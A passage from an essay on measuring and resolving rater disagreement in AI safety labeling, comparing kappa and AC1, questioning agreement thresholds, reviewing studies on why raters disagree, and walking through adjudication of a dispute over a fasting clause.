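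Kappa is also unstable when so few items are unsafe. If the raters had agreed on two more unsafe outputs, one that only the first rater had marked unsafe and one that only the second had, raw agreement would rise from 0.80 to 0.82 and kappa from 0.05 to 0.20. In the balanced case, the same change raises kappa only from 0.60 to 0.64.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described in social media comments, reports kappas of 0.000 on subsets where one rater gave every item the dominant label. Chance agreement then equals raw agreement, whatever labels the other rater gives. If both raters give every item the same label, kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A team of strict raters labeling only fasting items would agree every time and still have an undefined kappa.

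Gwet's AC1 keeps the same fraction but uses another chance term:

Aₑ = Σ Pₖ(1 − Pₖ) / (K − 1)

K is the number of labels. With two labels, the chance term is 2P(1 − P), where P is the pooled share of either label. It is largest, at 0.5, when the labels are evenly split, and shrinks towards zero as one label's share approaches 1. In the balanced case, AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa. In the rare-label case, the chance term is 0.211 and AC1 is about 0.75. Making the unsafe label rare therefore lowers kappa by 0.55 and raises AC1 by 0.15, though the raters disagree just as often.

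The gap can be as large with real ratings. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two raters scored the evidence and justifications that language models produced for German claims. Alpha averaged 0.157, while AC2, the weighted version of AC1, averaged 0.764. For one quality, alpha was slightly negative even though 92% of the paired scores were within one point of each other. The researchers reasonably conclude that the raters had no large disagreement and that alpha was low because the scores varied too little from item to item.

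For a safety guideline, though, AC1 can be falsely reassuring. Two raters who mark 12% of outputs unsafe at random, without reading them, agree on 78.9% of outputs on average, which gives an AC1 of 0.73. The real raters in the rare-label case reach only 0.75. Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa by arguing that reliable raters must be able to tell the categories apart, which is tested by whether they agree on the rare one. Since a safety project exists mainly to find unsafe outputs, kappa is the more useful warning here, although the four counts in the table are more useful than either coefficient.

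### Where the thresholds come from

The best-known scale for kappa comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and wanted consistent words for discussing one example, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The two neurologists agreed on 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, which gives a kappa of 0.208. That rounds to 0.21, which is "fair", but a value 0.01 lower would be "slight".

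Computational linguists mostly took their thresholds for acceptable agreement from Krippendorff's work on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. In a 1996 article that made chance-corrected agreement standard in the field, Jean Carletta reported that content analysts regard values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio checked the original and found that Krippendorff had proposed the 0.67 threshold very cautiously. He later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio's own experience led them to favour 0.8 if a threshold is needed, but they doubt that one figure suits every purpose and note that some useful collections reached only about 0.7.

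More lenient thresholds are still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as generally acceptable and 0.8 as strong. A kappa of 0.65 is therefore acceptable by that guide and substantial on Landis and Koch's scale, but too low for even a tentative conclusion by the thresholds Carletta reported. None of these thresholds is based on measuring how much disagreement a reward model can tolerate.

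Using one coefficient's scale to interpret another creates a further problem. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same diagnoses showed moderate agreement by kappa and substantial agreement by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1.

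### Reaching the threshold without better labels

When a client or journal expects an agreement score of 0.67 or 0.8, a project that falls short can raise its score in several ways without improving the labels.

A project can raise kappa by dropping hard items. Suppose the researchers in the balanced case decide that ten of the 20 disputed outputs, five from each direction, are too ambiguous to use. The raters now agree on 80 of 90 items, and kappa rises from 0.60 to 0.78. There can be good reasons to leave out items that nobody can label, but the new figure applies only to the easier material. If similar outputs stay in the training data, or users keep asking about fasting, the problem remains and the project is no longer measuring it.

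Merging categories can have an even larger effect. Artstein and Poesio cite a study by Jean Véronis of how people assign dictionary senses to nouns, in which agreement rose from about 0.45 to 0.86 after he grouped senses together. A coarser scheme is often sensible, but it can hide ambiguity in a guideline. Suppose the labels are "violation", "borderline" and "acceptable", and strict raters mark the fasting response as a violation while lenient raters call it borderline. Combining those two labels into "needs review" removes the disagreement from the statistics, but the clause is still ambiguous. Artstein and Poesio add that merging labels afterwards is not equivalent to running the study with fewer labels, since raters might have chosen differently if they had seen only the coarser options.

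Removing a rater can turn a middling coefficient into a perfect one. Say three raters label 100 items and all agree on 80 of them, half safe and half unsafe. The other 20 depend on the fasting clause, which two raters read strictly and one leniently. Fleiss' kappa is 0.73. Without the lenient rater it is 1.00, though neither remaining rater has changed a label. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) uses a related procedure for a better purpose, replacing one human rater at a time with a language model and recomputing alpha to measure how much each substitution changes the group's agreement. A project could use the same approach to check how much its coefficient depends on one person.

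The project can also measure agreement after the raters have talked. If the two raters in the balanced case discuss their 20 disputes and settle 15, raw agreement becomes 0.95 and kappa about 0.90, provided the labels stay evenly split. OpenAI's summarization researchers also saw agreement rise on the comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may well improve the final labels, but agreement reached this way cannot show that new raters would choose the same labels from the written guideline. Krippendorff therefore requires raters to work independently when the aim is to test reproducibility.

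Tight deadlines can raise agreement. James cites research suggesting that hurried raters make superficial judgments, and raters who use the same shortcut will agree more often than raters who think each output through.

### Repeatability, correctness and causes

A coefficient estimates how repeatable the labels are under the conditions of the test. A high value gives reason to expect that similar raters with the same training and guideline would label similar items in much the same way. Artstein and Poesio also infer that the raters have "internalized a similar understanding" of the guidelines. That inference requires that the raters worked independently, and it doesn't establish where the understanding came from.

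Repeatable labels can still be wrong. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses may share a prejudice, and raters may likewise share a misreading. James notes that an oversimplified or biased guideline can also produce high agreement. For example, raters could easily apply "Mark every output that mentions food as a violation" consistently, but it would be useless as a rule about dangerous dieting.

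Kappa also does not show why raters agree. A team can be strict because its members believe in strictness, because they were trained to be strict, or because lenient raters failed the entry test, and kappa can be the same in each case. Measuring agreement between separately trained teams would give better evidence of the reason.

Low values are just as ambiguous. At a kappa of 0.60, the disagreements may be random slips, or they may all come from a single clause. Artstein and Poesio report simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned well from very noisy labels when the disagreements had no pattern, but badly from much more reliable labels when they did. Strict and lenient readings produce patterned disagreement, so a reward model may learn badly from the fasting labels even if their kappa is acceptable. Data with a poor kappa may still be useful.

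### What to report with a coefficient

A project should report when it measured agreement. *Move Fast and Mend Things* gives figures from before its two raters resolved their differences, which is the right stage for judging how well independent raters agree. A project should also report which version of the guideline the raters used. Agreement often rises as authors revise the guideline, so a value from the last round is weak evidence about labels from earlier rounds.

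The report should then state how many items there were, whether they were a random sample of live work, which ones the researchers left out, and how common each label was. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff recommends a sample large enough for each category to produce at least five chance agreements. At the 12% rate of the rare-label case, raters would agree on "unsafe" by chance only 1.44 times per 100 items, so the sample would need about 350 items. Adding extra unsafe outputs reduces the number of items needed, but kappa then measures agreement on the enriched sample, not on the live work.

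An overall figure also needs a breakdown by label and by clause. Artstein, in a later chapter, warns that a single coefficient can hide differences between items and between raters. In the earlier 20-item example, raw agreement of 81% was an average of about 90% on the uncontested items and 52% on the fasting items. Publishing only the average would not show that one clause needed a decision.

The report should also include the number of raters, how the project chose and trained them, and whether they worked alone. If candidates had to pass a test with contested gold items, the number who failed is part of the result. Long-standing collaborators may agree because they know what the researchers want, while strangers with only the written guideline might not. Such details are often missing. James cites Klie and colleagues, who analyzed 591 language datasets and found uneven quality control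 and many kappa values with no account of label imbalance, sample size or the raters' expertise.

Finally, a coefficient should be reported with a confidence interval. A standard large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.76 for the balanced case and −0.17 to 0.27 for the rare-label case. For alpha, researchers usually use the bootstrap. They draw items at random from the sample with replacement, recompute alpha, repeat this several hundred times and measure the spread of the results. With rankings like InstructGPT's, they should draw whole prompts, because comparisons from the same ranking are not independent and drawing them separately makes the interval too narrow.

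Such an interval accounts only for variation in which items were sampled. It leaves out variation in which raters were chosen, which can matter more when there are only two. Artstein and Poesio advise using more than two, partly to reduce the risk that all of them share "a deviant reading of the annotation guidelines". Even ignoring the choice of raters, the interval for the balanced case extends well above and below 0.67, so 100 items are too few to tell whether the project has met that threshold.

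## Finding out why raters disagree

Low agreement is a reason to look for the cause, because the right response depends on it. Raters who make mistakes or misunderstand the task need better training and checking. An unclear clause needs rewriting. If raters understand a clause and object to what it requires, neither training nor rewording will remove the objection, and the developer has to decide whose view the guideline should follow. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) call these causes operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They point out that majority vote, the usual way of resolving disagreements, treats all three alike.

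### A test for each cause

To find slips, a project can give raters the same items again after a delay, in the same format and without showing them their earlier labels. Most slips won't recur, but a rater who reads the guidelines a particular way should do so again. Suppose the 100 raters in the fasting example also slip at random on 5% of items. Each rater then gives the same label twice on about 90% of the fasting items (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), while two raters drawn at random agree on only about 52%, a gap too large for slips to explain. If two raters agreed about as often as one rater agrees with themselves, slips could account for all of the disagreement.

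The length of the delay matters because raters may remember their answers after an hour and may have changed their minds after six months. The test also can't distinguish a careless rater from a hesitant one who leans towards a different reading each time.

A rater who misunderstands the task, for example by judging the whole conversation instead of only the model's response, will make the same mistake next month. The project can catch this by restating the task, which doesn't change the policy, or by including items that would get opposite labels under the two understandings, such as an abusive message followed by a faultless refusal.

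To test for unclear wording, the guideline authors clarify the clause and ask for new labels. In the fasting example, they might add, "Stating how long a person can fast counts as encouragement, even without urging." Raters should then label fasting items they haven't seen before, so that they have to apply the rule rather than repeat an earlier answer. Some raters should do the same with the old wording, as a control. If agreement rises to about 90% with the new wording and stays near 52% with the old one, the old wording was causing the disagreement. If agreement doesn't rise, the new sentence may be unclear too, or some raters may be refusing to apply it. Asking raters to explain the clause in their own words helps distinguish these possibilities.

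The test for differing values comes last, because a rater who misreads a clause may be objecting to a rule that isn't there. Once raters agree on what the clause requires, the project asks them whether they accept it. Suppose all 40 lenient readers now mark violations, but 15 of them think the rule keeps harmless facts from adults. All 40 give the same labels, so only their answers reveal the 15 who object. Those answers shouldn't affect pay. In a prescriptive project they don't change any labels either, but the authors learn that the rule is contested.

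### Why wording and values are hard to separate

The authors could just as well have clarified the fasting clause by writing "Only urging counts as encouragement." Both versions are clear, and both fit the original wording. Choosing between them means weighing the danger to a user with an eating disorder against the interests of a user who is fasting for religious reasons or is just curious. An author who clarifies the wording therefore also settles a conflict of values, perhaps without noticing. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy requiring outputs to "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", where any clarification would favour someone's understanding of those words.

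Values can also influence how a rater reads an unclear clause. Someone who has watched a relative starve themselves may find the strict reading obvious. So when agreement rises after a clarification, it shows that clearer wording was enough to bring the labels together, but the raters' values may still have differed.

Some clarifications are only about wording. For example, hardly anyone will mind whether "the response" includes text quoted from the user, as long as the guideline settles it. A rough check is whether the raters whose reading was rejected object once they understand the choice. If few do, the dispute can be described as "unclear wording", but if many do, the guideline writers have made a policy decision and should treat it as one.

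### Inferring raters' rules from their labels

These tests take up labeling time, and collecting written reasons takes even more. The reasons can also be misleading, because people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues, a team at Apple, therefore try to infer each rater's rules from a project's existing labels.

They first use a language model to list concepts relevant to safety, such as the mention of a weapon, and mark which concepts are present in each text. For each rater, they then fit a simple model that predicts the rater's labels from the concepts. One version gives every concept a weight of zero or more and predicts "unsafe" when the weights of the concepts present add up to a threshold. The other learns combinations, so that a text is unsafe if it contains A and B, or C and D. A strict rater's rule might be "the user asks about fasting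 and the response gives a number of days", and a lenient rater's "the response urges fasting". Both versions treat a text as safe by default, and adding a concept can never change a prediction from unsafe to safe.

The researchers tested the method on five language models acting as raters, which disagreed with one another on 10–20% of the items in one dataset. On responses about drugs and weapons, the fitted models predicted 71–83% of the labels they had not been fitted to. On a second dataset, they predicted 74–80%. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy as above 80%, but only the better cases reached that level. The combination rules found only 47–78% of the unsafe labels on the first dataset and 48–62% on the second.

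In another check, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. They recovered the difference by comparing the two fitted models. That is encouraging, but a rater who ignores a whole topic is much easier to detect than one who interprets a single verb leniently.

The researchers also had GPT-4o slightly edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts a fitted model relied on, then asked the original rater to label the texts again. The fitted model's prediction matched the new label for most of the edited texts. This is some evidence that the concepts influenced the labels and were not merely correlated with them, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

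### Three patterns in 350 conversations

Oesterling and colleagues then studied human raters using the public dataset DICES, in which 123 raters each judged the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and users trying to provoke it. The raters had to judge only the chatbot's responses, so a polite refusal of a hateful request should count as safe. Safety experts supplied a gold label for each conversation. The researchers fitted combination rules to each rater's labels and to the gold labels, then looked for rules that appeared in a rater's model but not in the experts' model. They found three patterns.

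- Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the user's message was harmful, even though the response was safe.
- Some marked a response as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. To them, deflection meant tacitly accepting what the user had said.
- Some objected to follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which can invite the user to continue.

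In the paper's examples of each pattern, the experts' label was "safe". The researchers class the first pattern as an operational failure and the other two as policy ambiguity, because the policy doesn't make clear whether deflecting or asking a question is good enough. They acknowledge that the raters who objected to deflection had a point.

The patterns are plausible, but the researchers assigned their causes by judgment. A rater could know that the policy tolerates deflection and think the policy is wrong, which would be a difference in values. Nobody restated the task to the first group or clarified the policy for the others and then collected new labels. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which raters disagree about what, but not why, and they leave it to future work to track whether policy changes raise agreement.

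I also can't tell how common the patterns are, since the researchers attribute each to "some" raters. The main text gives no accuracy figures for the models of individual people, and 350 labels per person is not much data for choosing among so many possible combinations of concepts, so some rules may fit by luck. I would therefore treat the patterns as good candidates for the tests above, which take little work to run once a team knows which clause to clarify.

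### What majority vote erases

The same study compares demographic groups by gender, age, education, and race or ethnicity. The researchers fitted rules to each group's majority labels. In one conversation a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responded kindly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

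A second example is less convincing. A rule specific to college-educated raters combined false claims, coordinated misinformation, a user discussing a possible action and a refusal by the chatbot. It picked out a conversation in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. The raters may well have objected to amateur medical advice, as the researchers suppose, but that objection isn't part of the rule, so the rule can separate the two groups' labels without explaining why they differ. The researchers don't claim that demographic identity causes the differences.

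They then counted the conversations that a group labeled unsafe but the majority of all raters labeled safe. Most groups had rules of their own that identified some of these conversations. A system trained only on the majority labels would not learn that those groups considered the responses harmful. The rules accounted for less of the disagreement among Gen Z, college-educated, female and white raters. These were the majority groups in their categories, so their rules were closer to those of the overall majority.

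As a remedy, Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules, so that an objection from any group marks a text as unsafe. But this protects only minorities who are stricter than the majority. In the fasting example, majority vote discards the view of the 40 lenient readers. The researchers' count would miss that view, and combining the rules would not restore it. The combined policy can also become stricter than any single group wants. That may be acceptable for a list of responses to review, but it is a doubtful way to represent everyone's values.

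### Choices that go against the principles

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, start from written principles and ask how much they leave to the rater. They take a pair of responses and check, for each principle on a list, which response follows it better, or whether neither does. There are three possible results:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours one response, and none favours the other.
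- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each response.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

The fasting response could produce a conflict between principles even if each one were clear. Giving the figure is more helpful and leaving it out is more cautious, so a guideline that requires both helpfulness and caution needs to rank them. In cases of indifference, where the principles don't favor either response, a rater has to choose on other grounds.

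Under consensus, the principles determine the answer, so Buyl and colleagues call it arbitrary to choose the other response. They measure arbitrariness as the share of consensus pairs in which the rater chose against the consensus, excluding pairs on which the rater had no preference. Choosing at random would give 50%. The human labels scored 28.9% in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Buyl and colleagues conclude that raters often use their discretion arbitrarily.

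I don't think the figures support that conclusion. The 21 principles came from a separate project, Collective Constitutional AI, and the raters had never seen them. Anthropic had asked the raters to use their own intuitions about harm, so they may have followed a consistent standard even when their labels departed from the principles.

"Consensus" is also a loose term here, because a pair counts as a consensus even if only one principle favours a response and the other 20 favour neither. One of the 21 principles is that an AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice. If only that principle distinguishes two responses, and a rater picks the one it disfavours because that response is more useful, the measure counts the choice as arbitrary.

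Finally, GPT-4o decided which response followed each principle better, and Buyl and colleagues admit that deciding whether a response is cruel or disrespectful also takes discretion. When language models took the raters' place, GPT-4o scored below 1% on both datasets because its choices were compared with its own judgments, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9.3% and 6.9%, and DeepSeek-V3 15.6% and 7.7%. The human figures therefore mix slips, unfamiliar principles and disagreement with GPT-4o in unknown proportions.

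The study also treats all the human labels in a dataset as the work of one rater. It finds that no principle always takes priority when principles conflict. That could mean that every rater is inconsistent, or that two groups of raters each apply a different fixed ranking.

The classification is still useful if a project applies it to its own clauses and has people judge a sample of the pairs. Where the clauses are in consensus but raters still disagree, rater mistakes are a natural thing to look for. Where the clauses conflict, the project has to rank them, which again means choosing between values. Where the clauses are indifferent, the project can write a new clause or accept that the labels will carry little information about the policy.

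### What a split among five raters shows

In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. They claim that clarifying their guidelines removed systematic ambiguity and that the remaining disagreement reflects hard cases. They built seven labeling tasks with detailed guidelines. Ten professional raters first labeled about 50 items per task and raised questions, and the researchers revised the guidelines in response. Five of the ten then independently labeled each of 1,500 items per task.

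They note that all five raters gave different labels on only about 1% of items. They argue that the labels would have diverged at random much more often if unclear guidelines were the main cause of disagreement. The table gives Ke and colleagues' results for each task.

| Task | Possible labels | Four or five raters agree | Two or three agree | No leading label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing categories | 31 | 86.1% | 13.9% | 0.0% |
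| Medical entities | 22 | 61.1% | 33.9% | 5.0% |
| Disease privacy | 2 | 80.1% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| Social text | 15 | 44.8% | 53.3% | 1.9% |
| Image–text relevance | 3 | 89.9% | 10.1% | 0.0% |
| Image classification | 24 | 82.5% | 17.5% | 0.0% |
| Image attribution | 3 | 62.3% | 36.6% | 1.1% |

The low figure does rule out random labeling in the tasks with many labels, since five people choosing blindly among 31 categories would all differ about 71% of the time. But an unclear clause rarely makes people choose blindly. It usually has two plausible readings, which divide raters into two groups. Five raters drawn from the fasting example would therefore never give a fasting item five different labels, however unclear the clause is. They would split three to two about 58% of the time, split four to one about 34% of the time, and all agree about 9% of the time.

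In three of the seven tasks, five raters can't choose five different labels because there are only two or three options. The image attribution task has three labels, yet 1.1% of its items have no leading label. Those items must be ties, such as two raters against two with one left over, so the figure of about 1% doesn't seem to include only five-way splits.

In one of the paper's examples, raters had to put a payment to the "Leisure Tea House" into a spending category. Three chose food and dining, which includes beverages according to the guideline, and two chose culture and leisure, which includes leisure venues such as bars and chess rooms. Each group could cite a clause, and the guideline had no rule for which clause took precedence. One more sentence in the guideline would probably settle the disagreement, though Ke and colleagues present it as the inherent ambiguity of a mixed business.

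The items on which only two or three raters agreed are therefore more informative than the five-way splits. In the disease privacy task, which has two labels, 19.9% of items split three to two. If all the raters read the guidelines the same way and made random errors on 5% of items, only about 2% would split that way. A 19.9% split rate would require an error rate of about 17% per rater, which seems high for trained professionals. Some of these items may simply be hard, but the figures are also consistent with many of the splits coming from clauses that can be read two ways.

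The pilot could easily have missed such clauses. If a clause matters for 1% of items, a random sample of 50 contains no relevant item about 60% of the time. Ke and colleagues also acknowledge that categories can overlap and that guidelines can hardly cover every case. Both points are hard to reconcile with the claim that ambiguity is no longer a systematic cause of disagreement.

A better check would use the labels the researchers already have. If the same raters consistently take the same side whenever a particular clause matters, they probably interpret the clause differently or have different values. If the sides change from item to item, the disagreement more likely comes from slips or hard cases. The researchers could then add a rule for tea houses and collect new labels for similar businesses.

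### How the task format changes the disputes

Even a correct explanation of why raters disagree may hold for only one way of asking the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset in two formats. In one, the students rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response and indicated how much better it was. Two students labeled each item, and the same students used both formats at different times. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

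Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But the students strongly disagreed about different items in the two formats. The overlap was only 0.25, where 1 would mean that the same items were disputed in both. I estimate that the overlap would have been between 0.1 and 0.15 if the disputes were unrelated. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under all conditions, and that disagreement depends largely on the format and the choice of raters. When they used small language models as raters, the overlap with the human disputes was below 0.07.

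Part of the low overlap may arise because ratings and pairwise comparisons measure different things. If one rater is harsher than another, they will disagree about ratings but may still prefer the same response. Similarly, a rater who reads the clause strictly and one who reads it leniently will rate the fasting response differently. But if both responses in a pair give a figure, the two raters may agree on which is better, and the comparison won't reveal their disagreement about the clause.

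The study also comes close to the relabeling test. When students judged which response was better in different formats, they agreed with themselves with a kappa of 0.50, compared with 0.38 to 0.40 between two students using the same format. If the format had stayed the same, this small gap would suggest that slips and wavering caused much of the disagreement and stable differences caused less. But the format changed, so a student may have changed an answer because the question was different. A project that wants to measure slips should therefore repeat the original question exactly, and try a different format only in a separate experiment.

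## Adjudicating disputes and revising the guideline

When two careful raters read a clause of the guideline differently, someone has to decide which label stands. Projects assign this decision to different people, and who makes it often determines the outcome.

### Who decides

The cheapest form of adjudication is a discussion between the raters who disagreed. It works well on slips, because a rater who overlooked a sentence usually concedes once the other points to it. On the fasting clause there is nothing to point to. Both raters can quote the word "encourage", so the more persuasive or more experienced one tends to win. A written handbook shifts the advantage to whoever can cite it. Na, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*, settled disputes about psychological defences this way, with joint review and consensus based on the handbook. (Agreement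 measured after such a discussion is inflated, so they reported the figure from before it.)

A third rater from the same pool can break the tie, but the result depends on which rater is drawn. In the fasting example, that rater has a 60% chance of being strict, so the project would rule strictly on about six disputes in ten and leniently on the rest, even though the responses are alike.

A senior researcher rules more consistently and can look at many disputes together, but the rulings then follow one person's reading. That person often wrote the guideline, so they know what a clause was meant to cover but may not notice how a stranger would read it.

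Subject experts and published sources are useful for resolving disputes of fact. A textbook can confirm how many days a healthy adult can fast, and a doctor can also describe how patients with eating disorders use such figures. Neither can establish whether the company wants its model to give the figure. If project leads ask the doctor to decide anyway, the doctor's own view of acceptable risk becomes the policy.

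### The same disputes before doctors and fact-checkers

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) gave the same disputed material to two kinds of adjudicator. They collected chatbot answers to medical questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections and split them into sections at line breaks. First-pass raters, who included medical professionals, students and AI researchers, marked the sections they thought contained factual errors. Agreement among these raters was low, with an alpha of 0.15. When they did agree, they nearly always agreed that a section had no errors, and they unanimously reported an error in only six sections.

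The researchers then had GPT-5 search for errors and sent 834 sections to adjudication. The first-pass raters had split on 402 of these, and GPT-5 alone had reported an error in another 389. Medical experts and fact-checkers, recruited through the research platform Prolific, judged all 834. Each adjudicator assessed the section before reading the comments of whoever had reported an error. The experts could then revise their verdicts, while the fact-checkers had to look for published evidence.

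Most sections had one adjudicator of each kind, but some had two of the same kind, which allows a comparison.

| Who is compared | Sections | Same verdict | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two medical experts | 114 | 81% | 0.05 |
| Two fact-checkers | 203 | 67% | 0.15 |
| An expert and a fact-checker | 834 | 73% | 0.18 |

(The coefficient is alpha in the first two rows and a version of Cohen's kappa for comparing groups in the third.)

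The coefficients are low partly because adjudicators found errors in most of the sections. Even so, a second expert would have reversed the first expert's ruling about a fifth of the time, and a second fact-checker would have reversed the first fact-checker's about a third of the time. Changing the adjudicator's profession seems to have mattered little more than changing the person, although the three rows cover different sections. Cecil and Freedman advise against treating any single judgment as the truth, and say they cannot separate adjudicators' mistakes from real disagreement.

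In 17.9% of sections, experts reported an error where fact-checkers found none, and the reverse happened in 9.1%. Experts also sided more often with first-pass raters who had reported an error. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the raters' comments may have influenced experts more, or that clinical experience let experts see problems that a search of published sources would miss.

The comments may have biased the adjudicators. First-pass raters had to write one only when they found an error, so adjudicators read the case for an error but not the case against it. Some experts who had seen no error changed their verdict after reading the comments. The comments may have alerted them to real errors they had missed, but the researchers acknowledge that a persuasive comment can also be wrong. The same procedure, applied to the fasting clause, would show the adjudicator only the strict rater's reason.

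The adjudicators also used a broader definition of error than the first-pass raters. The first-pass guideline excluded reference checking, and missing information did not count towards a section's error label. Adjudicators were told that comments could concern missing information, and experts could count a nonexistent publication as a minor inaccuracy. Some of the errors that first-pass raters "missed" were therefore not errors under their guideline.

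The choice of final labels greatly affected GPT-5's measured accuracy. Judged only by the sections on which all first-pass raters had agreed, 2% of the errors it reported were real. When the researchers added rulings from either experts or fact-checkers, the figure was 90%. GPT-5 found 71% of the errors in the experts' version of the labels and 80% in the fact-checkers', while an individual first-pass rater found only about a fifth in either. GPT-5's scores on the adjudicated labels are probably too high because the adjudicators had read its comments, but the 2% figure was plainly misleading too.

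### Which disputes reach a ruling

Adjudicators can only rule on cases that reach them. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete process for handling disputes. The benchmark tests whether AI tutors undermine learning, for instance by giving away answers. People checked its student questions in three stages.

| Stage | Raters | What they check | What happens if they disagree |
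|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six undergraduates, two labels per item | Whether the question is sound and realistic | Discussion, then a senior researcher |
| 2 | Three doctoral students, with a second label on 30% of items | Whether the question fits its assigned risk category | Discussion, then a senior researcher |
| 3 | 24 crowd workers, three labels per item | The same, with simpler definitions | Majority vote, or a senior researcher if all three differ |

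In the third stage, 152 items went to the senior researcher. Hazra and colleagues report this as 4.2% of 3,600 items, but that total is uncertain. If 24 workers each labeled 150 items, as the main text states, they produced 3,600 labels, enough for only 1,200 items with three labels each, and nearly 13% of items went to the senior researcher.

Either figure covers only items on which one worker chose "aligned", one "not aligned" and one "unsure". When two workers outvoted a third, the protocol didn't require anyone to ask why they disagreed. In one of the paper's examples, a student asks the tutor to check their reasoning. Two workers thought this didn't fit the assigned category and one thought it did, and the majority vote decided the label.

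Under this rule, the fasting clause would reach the senior researcher only if someone chose "unsure". Three raters from the original pool would split two to one on 72% of fasting items. The final label would be strict on about 65% of all fasting items and lenient on the other 35%, without anyone having ruled on the clause. A low escalation rate can therefore result from a protocol that hides disputes rather than from a clear guideline.

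Another check in the same project did catch conflicts between stages. Of 1,500 items, the doctoral students judged 57 to be in the wrong category after the undergraduates had accepted them. The senior researcher removed 21 whose questions had missed their intended risk. The other 36 were ambiguous between categories, so the researcher kept them and flagged them to show later users that more than one answer was reasonable.

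The doctoral students' objections also clustered. Of their "misaligned" and "borderline" labels, 23.4% involved confusion between the category for tutors that do the student's thinking and the category for tutors that stop students from checking their own work. When the same confusion recurs, adding a sentence to the guideline is likely to help more than ruling on each case separately.

### One fasting dispute, from two labels to a rule

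Suppose the project in the fasting example has 500 responses that state how long a person can fast, and two raters from the original pool label each one. On average, both raters mark a violation on 180 responses, both pass 80, and they disagree on 240. One of those 240 responses goes to adjudication.

The strict rater writes that the figure could become a target, and the lenient rater writes that a person fasting for religious reasons needs to know where the danger begins. They talk it over, find that neither has overlooked anything, and pass the dispute to the policy lead. She consults a doctor, who confirms the figure and says some patients do treat such numbers as goals, but cannot estimate how many of the people asking are patients. The policy lead decides that serious harm to a few users outweighs the inconvenience to the rest, and rules that the response is a violation.

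So far the ruling covers only one response. The strict reading becomes the rule when she adds a sentence to the guideline: "Stating how long a person can fast counts as encouragement, even without urging." Passing such a response was a reasonable reading of the clause before this addition, but is an error after it.

When the adjudicator adds a sentence to the guideline, she should also write down her reason, because raters will have to interpret the new sentence too. Suppose a history student asks how long hunger strikers survived. A response that gives the number of days violates the wording but may not conflict with the reason behind it, although someone else could use the same number as a fasting target. Raters will disagree again, but the written reason will at least give the next adjudicator a basis for deciding.

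The next step is to add gold items. One contains a fasting figure and is labeled "violation". It needs to be paired with an item labeled "acceptable", such as a response that gives no figure and describes the warning signs that mean a person should stop fasting. Without the second item, raters could pass the test by marking everything about fasting as a violation.

Items labeled before the ruling are easier to get wrong. The ruling applies to the 240 responses on which raters split and to the 80 that two lenient raters passed without dispute. If the project relabels only the disputed items, 16% of its fasting labels will still follow the rejected reading. In Cecil and Freedman's study, too, hundreds of the sections sent to adjudication had raised no objection from any first-pass rater. Someone has to search all the responses for fasting figures, including those on which raters agreed. A person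 should then check each match before changing its label, because the search will also pick up responses that only mention fasting.

The project can still keep a record of the lenient rater's reason. The policy lead saw one strict and one lenient rater, so she couldn't tell how common the lenient reading was. The first labels would have shown her that 400 of the 1,000 ratings followed it. She can include that number in the ruling, along with the argument about religious fasting. If users later complain, or the company builds a product for clinicians, a reviewer could start from that note. If the project instead overwrites the old labels, its data will contain 1,000 violation labels and no record of the disagreement.

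### How agreement moved over rounds of revision

Two recent projects published agreement figures for successive rounds of revision. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) looked for enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated, in tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. Three student volunteers labeled 156 tweets in four sets of 36 to 40 and met after each set. Their agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme, measured by alpha, rose from 0.018 in the first set, barely above chance, to 0.454 in the third, then fell to 0.310 in the fourth.

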